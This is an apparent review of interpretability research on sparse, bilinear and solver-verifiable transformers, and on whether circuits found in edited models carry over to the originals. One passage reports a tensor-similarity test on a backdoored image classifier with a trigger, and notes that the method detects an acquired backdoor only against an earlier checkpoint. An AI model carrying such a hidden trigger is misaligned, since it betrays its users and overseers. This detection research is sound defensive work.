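Researchers can also test whether sparse weights are interpretable without using a pruning algorithm. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) chose single nonzero weights from the MLPs and looked for a short rule describing when each one matters. They set each weight to zero, found the positions in a text where the predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as small Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

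Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model and $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. To score a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, which gives a loss $L_f$, and computed

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

They then kept the weight only where the rule does not apply and called the resulting recovery the inverse. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. For example, suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply lowers the loss to 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1.

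The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse. The score here is 0.9, and it has to be at least 0.75. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all positions, because a rule that applied everywhere would score perfectly and explain nothing. A rule that picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5.

The table shows how many of the sampled weights had a rule that passed when tested on text the language model had not seen. For the last column, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each rule on ten separate samples and required a reliably high average.

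| Model | Weights set to zero | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | about 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | about 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | none | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | none | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison, and the sparse one has more than six times the share of reliably explained weights. The sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects on the loss, so smaller effects alone don't explain why weights in dense models are harder to explain. The percentages are less certain, since using a different language model to write the rules changed them by up to 30 points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

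Explaining single weights can reveal detail that is missed when explaining whole neurons. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other categories. How well a rule explains a weight depends heavily on what information the rule can use. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could also use the eight previous tokens scored 0.83.

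Most nonzero weights still lack a reliable rule, even in the sparsest model. Some may have a role that short Python functions can't express, such as responding to any phrase that refers to a person. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

### Removing weights after training

Removing weights from a finished model would take much less compute than training a sparse one, but it doesn't seem to have the same benefits. In Zhang's image classifiers, it left circuits with fewer weights but slightly more nodes. After Zhang removed 70 percent of the weights and fine-tuned the model to recover its accuracy, a circuit for recognizing one class of images took up 15.8 percent of all nodes, compared with 15.0 percent in the original.

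The neurons and features were no clearer either. Zhang measured how well the neurons most relevant to a class separated its images from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The neurons scored 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 in a fine-tuned control and 0.791 in a model with 70 percent of its weights removed. The corresponding scores for features found with sparse autoencoders were 0.687, 0.673 and 0.661. Fine-tuning alone accounts for the whole decline in the neuron scores and about half of the decline in the feature scores.

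Zhang designed the circuit search to avoid two of the faults that Drori had found. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. Each normalization layer also had to divide by a number at least as large as in the full model, so that deleting nodes could not amplify the remaining ones. Without this limit, the circuits of the sparser models could look smaller than the original model's.

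A separate experiment suggests that these circuits contain what the model needs. Zhang removed 70 percent of the weights without fine-tuning, which badly hurt performance on some classes, and then restored the removed weights in one class's circuit. This undid 93 percent of the damage, summed over 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42 percent.

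Zhang's results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, whose networks were sparse for much of their training. Zhang argues that a network can organize its computation around having few connections if it has few while it learns, whereas removing weights afterwards only removes parts of a computation it has already learned. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start.

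## Combining several replacements in one model

Removing only the normalization from GPT-2 didn't improve attribution patching, probably because other nonlinearities remained. Exact methods often work only if every step on the path has a simple enough form, so replacing one part may bring no benefit until the others change too.

An experiment in *Reading Why* (2026) starts with a text classifier whose score is a polynomial when the sums that scale its attention weights are held fixed. To divide the score among the words, the method adds up gradients along a straight path from a neutral input to the real one. Along this path, the gradient is a polynomial in one variable, so evaluating it at a fixed number of points gives the total exactly, and the words' shares add up to the score.

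Replacing the bilinear MLP with a GELU one lowered accuracy only slightly, from 79.0 to 77.1 percent. But the shares no longer matched the score. The median gap was 0.004 and the largest was 6. The ranking of the words also got worse. The top-ranked word affected the answer in 27 percent of cases, down from 45, while the five lowest-ranked words, which should hardly matter, affected it in 11 percent, up from 2.

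### Replacing every part that a solver can't handle

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani replaces softmax, GELU and LayerNorm in the same model so that a solver can prove statements about the model's circuits. A solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. To check that a circuit always closes a string with the right quotation mark, a researcher encodes the circuit as formulas and has the solver search a chosen set of prompts for one on which the circuit chooses the wrong mark. If the solver shows that there is no such prompt, the claim is proved for that set. If it finds one, it returns that prompt as a counterexample.

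Solvers cope well with addition, multiplication by constants, comparisons and choices between a limited number of cases. The exponentials in softmax, the square root and division in LayerNorm and the smooth curve of GELU are all much harder for them. Somani replaced GELU with LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant. Softmax gave way to sparsemax, a function that Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced to produce attention weights of exactly zero. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

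$$p_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\, 0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i p_i = 1$$

For example, three tokens might have scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. If all three kept some weight, the threshold would be (2.2 − 1)/3 = 0.4, but the third score is below that, so the third token gets no weight. The first two scores give a threshold of (2.1 − 1)/2 = 0.55, and subtracting it from them leaves weights of 0.65 and 0.35. Softmax would have given the three tokens 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. A token whose score is at least 1 higher than every other score gets all the weight.

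As long as the same tokens stay above the threshold, the weights are linear functions of the scores. In the example, the first weight is $(z_1 - z_2 + 1)/2$. The third score doesn't appear in this formula, so a token with zero weight doesn't affect the other tokens' weights unless its score rises above the threshold. In the sparse attention of Draye and colleagues, by contrast, a token behind a closed gate still affects the other tokens' weights.

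### Losses at GPT-2 scale

Somani first looked for a normalization layer that a solver could handle. The best candidate, BandNorm, subtracts the average from a token's vector, separates the positive entries from the negative ones, controls the total size of each group, and recombines them. It needs no square root and no division by a measured size. The table gives losses for models of GPT-2 Small's size, all trained from scratch except the one without normalization.

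| Model | OpenWebText loss | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (softmax, GELU, LayerNorm) | 3.1340 | |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 | +0.0633 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | +0.0629 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, no normalization | 3.2056 | +0.0716 |
| BandNorm only | 3.3180 | +0.1840 |

Sparsemax accounts for most of the combined model's increase in loss, and LeakyReLU adds nothing measurable. BandNorm alone raises the loss more than twice as much as the other three changes together. Somani therefore dropped it and removed the normalization by fine-tuning, freezing the layers one after another as both Heimersheim and Baroni et al. had done. After 5,000 steps, folding the constants into the weights gave a loss of 3.2056, 0.0087 above that of the source model with LayerNorm.

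The 0.0087 probably understates how much the changes hurt performance, because the source model didn't get the 1.3 billion tokens of extra training and there was no fine-tuned control. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 57.2 to 52.5 during the same run, slightly below the baseline's 53.0. Removing normalization is unlikely to have caused this improvement, so the extra training probably helped.

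### What the solver can prove

Somani states four claims about a circuit, all limited to a fixed list of prompts and to a choice between two answers:

- The circuit gives the same answer as a simple reference program.
- Changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter don't change the answer.
- Removing any one connection changes the answer to at least one prompt.
- Changing every coordinate of the final residual vector by up to a small amount $\epsilon$ doesn't change the answer.

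With BandNorm, the last claim could not be proved reliably even in a tiny model with about 8,000 weights. One such model passed all four checks on two tasks, closing quotes and closing brackets. In a second model with the same intended design, the robustness check returned "unknown" for half of the 128 inputs in each task, however small the disturbance. BandNorm follows different linear formulas depending on which entries are positive and which limits apply. The proof follows only one formula, so the check returns "unknown" if the disturbance could make BandNorm switch to another. Somani found no disturbance that changed a decision.

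Without normalization, the problem disappears, because the two logits are linear in the final vector. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.12, and the two answers' columns in the unembedding matrix differ by (3, −1, 2). Changing each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $6\epsilon$, so the answer is safe for any $\epsilon$ below 0.02. In general,

$$\text{safe radius} = \frac{\text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(t)}{\sum_i |u_{y,i} - u_{t,i}|}$$

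where $y$ is the circuit's answer, $t$ is the alternative, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are their columns.

Even with these three replacements, the formulas were intractable for the solver at GPT-2's size, with 768 coordinates. Attention still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and all of these depend on the input, so the formulas contain products of unknowns.

It was also difficult to find a small circuit that was right on every prompt, as a proof requires. Somani searched for circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on new ones. The bracket circuits were right on 247 of 256 new prompts in the first round and on 255 of 256 in the second. In the third round, the bracket circuit got all 512 right, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads. A quote circuit with 17 connections missed one prompt out of 512.

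### Building the circuit instead of finding it

Somani then replaced the query-key calculation in two heads with short programs that chose which tokens to attend to based on their identities and positions. The heads kept their value and output matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning could restore the right answers, but the model learned not to rely on the programs, so removing both heads no longer changed its decisions.

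The solution was to freeze all other weights and train only the value and output matrices of the two heads. With these heads removed, the model is identical before and after training, so training can't have created a new path that bypasses them.

The final circuit has three connections: from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to one program head in a later layer, and from that head to the logits. It has the same outline as the quote-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues. All four claims hold on 1,280 prompts, and each connection is necessary for 640 of them. The proof covers only small disturbances, because the smallest safe radius is 0.015, while the final vector's coordinates have a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the model without normalization.

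The solver plays a modest role here. Fixing a prompt also fixes the program's choice of tokens and the sign of every number that enters LeakyReLU, so the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions. The whole check took 67 seconds, with no measurable time spent on searching. For the first three claims, running the circuit on every prompt would show nearly as much. The solver is more useful for the robustness claim, which covers infinitely many disturbances that can't be tested one by one.

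The model can also close quotes without the circuit. With both program heads removed, the full model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, and it had this backup route before the programs were installed. Somani also kept a counterexample from outside the list of prompts and did not verify a bracket circuit at this scale. Installing and training the program heads raised perplexity from 24.67 to 25.57, or about 0.036 nats, four times the measured increase from removing normalization. The proof therefore applies to one behaviour of a model that Somani altered to make that behaviour provable.

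### Networks made only of additions and multiplications

Another combination replaces every nonlinear step with multiplication. The MLPs become bilinear, and attention drops softmax. In bilinear attention, each head has two sets of queries and keys, and the attention weight is the product of two scores:

$$a_{ij} = (q_i \cdot k_j)\,(q'_i \cdot k'_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

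Scores of 3 and 2 give a weight of 6, while scores of 3 and −2 give −6. The weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. Bilinear attention makes the algebra simpler, but the weights are rarely zero, so an analyst still has to consider just as many connections.

Each entry of a query, key or value is a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's vector. Each term of the head's output is a product of five such sums, so the head computes a polynomial of degree 5. A bilinear MLP computes a polynomial of degree 2. The residual stream only adds, and adding polynomials or substituting one into another gives a polynomial, so the whole network is a single polynomial from the embeddings to the logits.

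That polynomial is too large to write out for a deep network because degrees multiply from layer to layer. Twelve blocks with one attention layer and one MLP each would reach a degree of $10^{12}$. But many calculations need only the layers' own matrices, combined one layer at a time. TensorLens, by Tarasov and colleagues, expresses an ordinary transformer as one large array of numbers without replacing any parts. That array changes with every input, whereas the polynomial's coefficients are the same for all inputs.

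### Measuring whether two networks compute the same function

The weight-based measure of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, called tensor similarity, relies on this. It is a cosine similarity between functions:

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert A(x)\rVert^2 \;\mathbb{E}\lVert B(x)\rVert^2}}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over inputs whose coordinates are independent and standard normal. For such inputs, the average of any product of coordinates has a known value, so one can calculate the similarity without running either network. For example, let $A = x_1x_2$ and $B = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3$. The averages of $AB$, $A^2$ and $B^2$ are 1, 1 and 2, so the similarity is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. A similarity of 1 means the two functions are the same up to a positive factor.

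In deeper networks, a low similarity score is harder to interpret because two networks can compute the same function and still score low. A full comparison would treat all orders of multiplication as equivalent, but this requires writing out the polynomial, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues treat them as equivalent only within each layer. For example, a network can compute $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ as $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ or as $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$, and their layer-by-layer formulas give these two versions a similarity of 0. This should matter less for successive checkpoints of one training run than for networks trained separately.

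The clearest test by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the backdoored image classifier, which labelled 96 percent of images with the black diamond as a 9. They scored each measure by how much more similar checkpoints were within the "before" and "after" groups than between them. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a difference of 0.09, comparing the raw weights gave 0.15, and tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 for the part of the network that produces the score for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs a checkpoint from before the change, so it can show that a model has acquired a backdoor but can't detect one in a model examined on its own.

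In another test, they trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 8, then added 9, removed it, and added it again. The part of the network for 9 changed at each step as expected, and the other digits' parts changed much less. For a layer that learned addition modulo 113, the similarity between checkpoints showed that the weights kept reorganizing after accuracy on new sums had reached 100%.

These models each had a single bilinear layer. The one language model had two attention layers and no MLPs, with 2.9 million weights, 2.1 million of them in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity divided its training into distinct phases, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown less thoroughly how to find the components responsible for changes than how to detect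 the changes.

Larger models with bilinear attention exist but don't fully meet the algebraic requirement. The 500-million-weight models in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* rescale each query and key by its own size, which is not a polynomial operation. They needed extra training data almost entirely because of bilinear attention, since swapping SwiGLU for bilinear MLPs made almost no difference. Even the 2.9-million-weight model divides by the size of the first token's vector before the unembedding. That scale is the same for every token in a text, so it interferes much less than ordinary normalization.

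### Named operations and separate streams

Some combinations aim to make a network's parts easier to name or separate, without making any analysis exact. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) keeps softmax but restricts what attention heads carry. A sigmoid keeps each entry of a value vector between 0 and 1, so the entry can indicate how strongly some feature is present. A second version computes two such numbers, $A$ and $B$, and passes on $AB$ ("A and B") and $A(1-B)$ ("A but not B"). If $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.8$, these are 0.72 and 0.18. The combined models have 125 million weights. A quarter or half of their MLP neurons use logical operations of this kind, and the rest still use GELU. Extra penalties during training push the numbers toward 0 or 1.

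The two changes partly work against each other. Oskin counts a value entry as selective if it varies with the text and is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 for more than half of the tokens. In the second version, 54 to 60 percent of the entries were selective with an ordinary MLP. With the logical MLP, only 30 to 35 percent were, and most of the others hardly varied. There is no baseline, because the measure can't be applied to an ordinary head, whose values have no limits. Only about half of the selective entries examined had a clear meaning.

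Oskin illustrates the result with the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". Using direct logit attribution, Oskin finds one neuron that promotes superlatives and another that promotes negations. The ordinary baseline has similar neurons, so the new design adds only the logical operation. For the superlative neuron, this operation combines two detectors for determiners such as "the", and Oskin can't explain why that produces superlatives. Oskin also didn't switch these neurons off to test the explanation.

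The two combined models performed about as well as the baseline after one pass through the training data. After a second pass, the baseline did better on every reported measure. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity was 78.1, compared with 98.2 and 94.6 for the combined models, a gap of about 0.2 nats. Oskin calls this parity because each model had only one training run, but the gap on LAMBADA was much smaller after the first pass, so it may not be due to chance.

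One failed run shows that a partial replacement can be worse than a complete one. Training worked with the sigmoid on 6 or all 12 of the heads in each layer, but it diverged with the sigmoid on 9. In some layers, the three ordinary heads wrote vectors 100 to 200 times as large as those of the restricted heads, apparently because they had to carry everything that the restricted heads couldn't. Oskin examined the model only after the failure was well under way, so the order of events is uncertain.

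Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, keep softmax and GELU but split the residual stream in two, with attention writing to one stream and the MLPs to the other. They also restrict how attention heads exchange information. In their recommended version, a single number for each pair of heads controls how much passes between them, so a 6-by-6 table describes the exchange among six heads. They trained small models, with fewer than 30 million weights, on school materials.

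This restriction raised the loss from 2.42 to 2.48 nats, and separating the heads completely, in the MLPs as well as in attention, raised it to 2.62. Kerce and Fox report the first increase as 2.5 percent, but their baseline already has two streams. In a separate experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. The total increase for the recommended version is therefore probably closer to 0.15 nats than to 0.06.

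There is limited evidence that these models are easier to understand. In 48 percent of cases, one head in a model with separate attention heads attended most strongly to the word that a pronoun or description referred to, compared with 25 to 30 percent for heads in the unrestricted model. Specialized heads should be easier to study, but Kerce and Fox did not trace a circuit through them. They also multiplied all attention scores by 16, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by only 16 percent in the recommended version, which they interpret as a sign that the model works by selecting single tokens. However, it rose by 20 percent with unrestricted exchange between heads and by 27 percent with no exchange, so restricting the exchange doesn't explain why the loss rises so little.

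## Whether findings carry over to the original model

Whether a circuit found in an edited model also explains the original depends on what the two models share. Three kinds of similarity are easy to confuse. The models may behave alike, giving the same outputs for the same texts. They may use the same parts, such as the same attention heads. Or they may run the same algorithm, computing the same intermediate results and combining them in the same way. A researcher who wants to understand the original usually needs the two models to share an algorithm, but most of the available evidence is about behaviour and parts.

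### Two ways to multiply

One of the researchers behind *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses multiplication to show why matching outputs are not enough to establish that two systems work the same way. Suppose one machine calculates 23 × 14 by adding up fourteen 23s. Another uses the method taught in school, multiplying 23 by 4 to get 92 and 23 by 10 to get 230, then adding the results. Both machines give 322, and they agree on every other pair of whole numbers, so comparing outputs cannot tell them apart.

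Interfering with the two machines shows that they work differently. The adding machine gives 299 if it skips one addition, while the school machine gives 92 or 230 if it skips one of its two products. Someone who had studied only the school machine would wrongly predict the effect of a fault in the adding machine.

The two machines could even share a unit that adds. Removing it would break both, although they use it differently. Conversely, two networks can run the same algorithm on different parts. In one proof that Sheng and Fu examined, the dense and sparse models used different components to carry out the same broad steps, in which attention selected what to read and copied it, and later MLPs raised the logits of the right answer.

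A reader of the transcoder work objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. By that standard, the two multiplying machines are interchangeable. But nobody can test a language model on every input, and knowing its algorithm is one of the few ways to predict what it will do on the others. Researchers also want to repair or remove parts of models, and the result depends on the algorithm even when the intact models always give the same outputs.

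Some edited models are trained to match the original model's predictions. Senthil Kumar chose this objective because training on the correct answers would have let the model relearn the task through whatever connections remained. He notes that the objective constrains only the outputs, so the internals must be tested separately.

### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Bridges are the most direct attempt so far to connect the internals of an edited model to those of an original. Gao and colleagues place one before each sublayer (attention or MLP), of which a 4-layer model has eight. Let $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ be the residual vectors of the dense and sparse models before sublayer $i$. An encoder $f_i$ translates from dense to sparse by multiplying by a matrix and keeping only the entries with the largest magnitudes. A decoder $g_i$ translates back using only a matrix multiplication.

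The sparse model and the bridges train together, while the dense model stays as it is. Besides the usual cross-entropy loss, the training objective includes a penalty for inaccurate translation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translate}} = \sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big)$$

A translation can have a low normalized mean squared error (NMSE) and still lose important information. If the type of an opening quotation mark accounts for one percent of the variation in the vectors, omitting it barely raises the NMSE, but the model can no longer close the string correctly.

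Hybrid runs, which switch models at sublayer $i$, address this problem. They go in both directions, from dense to sparse ($d\to s$) and from sparse to dense ($s\to d$). If $y^d$ is the dense model's own prediction, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^d,\, y_i^{d\to s}\big) + \text{KL}\big(y^d,\, y_i^{s\to d}\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. With eight sublayers there are 256 ways to choose which model runs each one. Gao and colleagues train only on runs with a single switch, which they describe as a first-order approximation to training on all of them.

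Matching the two models at every sublayer is a much stronger constraint than matching their final outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) makes a similar point about sorting. Many algorithms sort a list correctly, but two with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. Two models matched at every sublayer can still differ in what they do within a sublayer.

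### Steering the dense model

To test a bridge, Gao and colleagues pick one channel of the sparse model that matters for a task and seems to encode a recognizable concept. They record its activation $a_t$ at every token $t$ of a prompt, and its activation $a'_t$ in a matched prompt where the concept is different. They then change the dense model's vectors by

$$\Delta h_t = \alpha\,(a'_t - a_t)\,g$$

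where $g$ is the channel's row in the bridge, rescaled because the two models' residual vectors differ in average size. The steering strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference).

One test used the task of closing a string with the right quotation mark. The sparse model's circuit resembled the 12-node circuit described earlier, and the chosen channel, at the input to the last attention layer, encoded the quote type. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a double-quoted string and moved the channel toward its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

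The result was weaker in the other test, where "while True" should be followed by a colon and "return True" by a new line. At the input to the last MLP, the sparse model has a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which all end in a colon. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a prompt ending in "return True" and moved this channel toward its value for "while True". The probability of a colon rose less steeply than in the first test. They interpret this as partly editing the dense model's information about how the line should end.

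Training never rewarded either model for responding correctly to a change in one channel, so the tests could have failed. But they check only a small part of each circuit. The quote test shows that the dense model reads the quote type from roughly the direction the bridge supplies. It doesn't show that the dense model, like the sparse circuit, computes the type with one detector neuron and one classifier neuron or moves the information with a constant query. A simpler method, such as subtracting the dense model's average activations on double-quoted strings from those on single-quoted ones, might also find a direction that works. To show that the sparse circuit adds something beyond such a method, a researcher would have to steer several of the circuit's nodes and check that the dense model responds in the order and combination the circuit implies.

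### Shared failures and shared difficulty

Gao and colleagues have two other pieces of evidence that sparse and dense models are alike. One is that dense models also fail on long nested lists, as the sparse model's bracket counter does. In the sparse model, the signal in the channel that encodes nesting depth shrinks as the list grows, and the failure follows the size of that signal. A dense model might fail for the same reason, or because it saw few long nested lists in training. Measuring whether the dense model's signal for nesting depth also shrinks would help to decide between these explanations.

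Sparse and dense models also predict largely the same tokens poorly. This similarity is in behaviour, and it is fairly weak evidence, because any two competent models will predict an arbitrary variable name poorly and the second half of a common phrase well.

Gao and colleagues call their work with bridges preliminary. They suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception, because sparse models require so much compute. However, two models that agree on a narrow set of texts may disagree elsewhere.

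### Matches that fail on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured this risk in small transformers. They trained two-layer models on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and tested whether the models could choose the right closing bracket at least ten positions after the opening one. The models were perfect on nesting patterns seen in training, almost perfect on new patterns and about 75 percent accurate when the nesting went deeper than in training. The models seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position in the first layer, then use it in the second layer to attend to the most recent bracket that was still open.

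Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer, as an analyst might before plotting it, by keeping only the main directions of variation in its 32-dimensional queries and keys. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified model often gave a different answer. With eight directions, the simplified model still did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The simplified vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the original needs for harder cases.

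Another simplification instead overstated the original model's performance. Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's softmax with attention to only the highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original on all the tests except those with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. At those depths, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but spreads too much over others, and the simplification hides that weakness. Sparse attention makes a similar change, so an edited model could also look more reliable than its original on long or deeply nested inputs.

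The gap also appeared in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. In models trained on Java, simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for a head that seems to be an induction head. On words that had appeared earlier in the same function, simplifying this head left 75 percent of the predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61 percent in one of the new languages. Deeper nesting in Java had no visible effect.

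A network's activations can vary little along a direction on familiar data even though the direction is essential. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a network that computes an easy and a hard feature of its input. With only the two directions along which its representation varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance on the hard feature.

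Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified one component at a time, without retraining. The edited models in this report were retrained after the change, which could make them either more or less faithful to the original. GPT-2 XL without normalization still failed on files with tabs, so retraining doesn't remove the problem.

### When a transcoder memorizes something the model did not

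A model whose MLPs have been replaced by other networks, called transcoders, is also a kind of edited model. Researchers usually build the attribution graph for a prompt from a version of this model. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, this version freezes the attention patterns and normalization scales and adds error terms for whatever the transcoders miss. It reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly, but the match is not evidence that the transcoders compute things the way the MLPs do, because the error terms guarantee it.

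Olah built a very small example in which they don't. The original computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two ReLU neurons per input:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers this solution. Olah then made 5 percent of the training data a single input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that activates on this input and produces the whole answer at once, while the original model handles the input like any other. The transcoder memorized the input because the sparsity penalty is lower with one active feature than with three.

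The two mechanisms give different outputs for inputs near the memorized one. Suppose the feature outputs (1, 1, 1) multiplied by $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$. It gives the right answer for the input (1, 1, 1). But if the first number falls to 0.9, the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) instead of the correct (0.9, 1, 1). An analyst who trusted the transcoder would conclude that the three numbers affect each other.

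Olah's remedy penalizes exactly this kind of difference. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer is the table of how fast each output changes with each input, and the extra penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is a random vector, which avoids computing the whole table. In the toy example the memorized feature disappeared. Olah describes these results as very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition should add small effects to the Jacobian that a clean explanation ought to leave out.

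### Circuits with missing steps

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to depart from the original, because a feature that reads from one layer can write to all later ones. The researchers behind *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* built a two-layer network by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. True is 1 and false is −1. The first layer has four neurons:

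$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is true and b is false, the first of these gives 1. If a and b are equal, the first two both give 0. A single neuron in the second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only if both XORs are true. The algorithm therefore has two steps, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks it.

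The cross-layer transcoder learned a lookup table in the first layer and reproduced every output for all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Four features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer directly. Four others handled the remaining cases. An analyst would see two parallel one-step circuits, although the network has one two-step circuit. Transcoders trained separately for each layer's computation did recover the second step.

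The training objective encourages this shortcut. The sparsity penalty applies to active features, and once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. Some versions also penalize the length of what a feature writes, measured over all its output vectors joined together. Four output vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, so the penalty for writing to four layers is only twice the penalty for writing to one.

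In GPT-2 Small, the researchers found the pattern this explanation predicts. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorization, but the per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph. Weakening them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", with a similar effect in a made-up licence. The features also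 responded at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 controls.

This makes it likely that the cross-layer graph left something out, but nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. The researchers acknowledge that the model may really have memorized the licence and that the extra steps may be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. In their ICML abstract, they call the evidence from language models preliminary. The toy result is stronger evidence because they wrote the algorithm themselves. It gives a reason to be careful with any edit that rewards sparsity, since a model trained to use few parts may reach its answer in fewer steps than the original did.

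### Circuits before and after an edit

Few studies compare circuits directly before and after an architectural change. Draye and colleagues measured a 40 to 50 percent overlap between circuits in sparse and dense GPT-2, which is reliably more than chance. They don't regard the mismatch as a failure, because they wanted simpler pathways rather than a copy of the dense circuit. But it means that a circuit found in the sparse model is at best a hypothesis about the dense one.

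Ordinary fine-tuning changes circuits too. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared the most important 5 percent of connections before and after fine-tuning on a task. Most of the connections that appeared or disappeared were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Findings about early layers might therefore transfer more easily, but an architectural edit can change early layers as well. For example, removing normalization from GPT-2 Medium eliminated the growth of the first token's vector at layer 3 of 24.

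Measures of overlap need a baseline for how much two searches of the same model agree. On a scale from 0 to 1, Sheng and Fu found an overlap of 0.163 between a dense and a sparse model, and 0.78 to 0.80 when they repeated a search on one model. But for the model with 75 percent of its weights set to zero, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so the high score alone is weak evidence that repeated searches agree.

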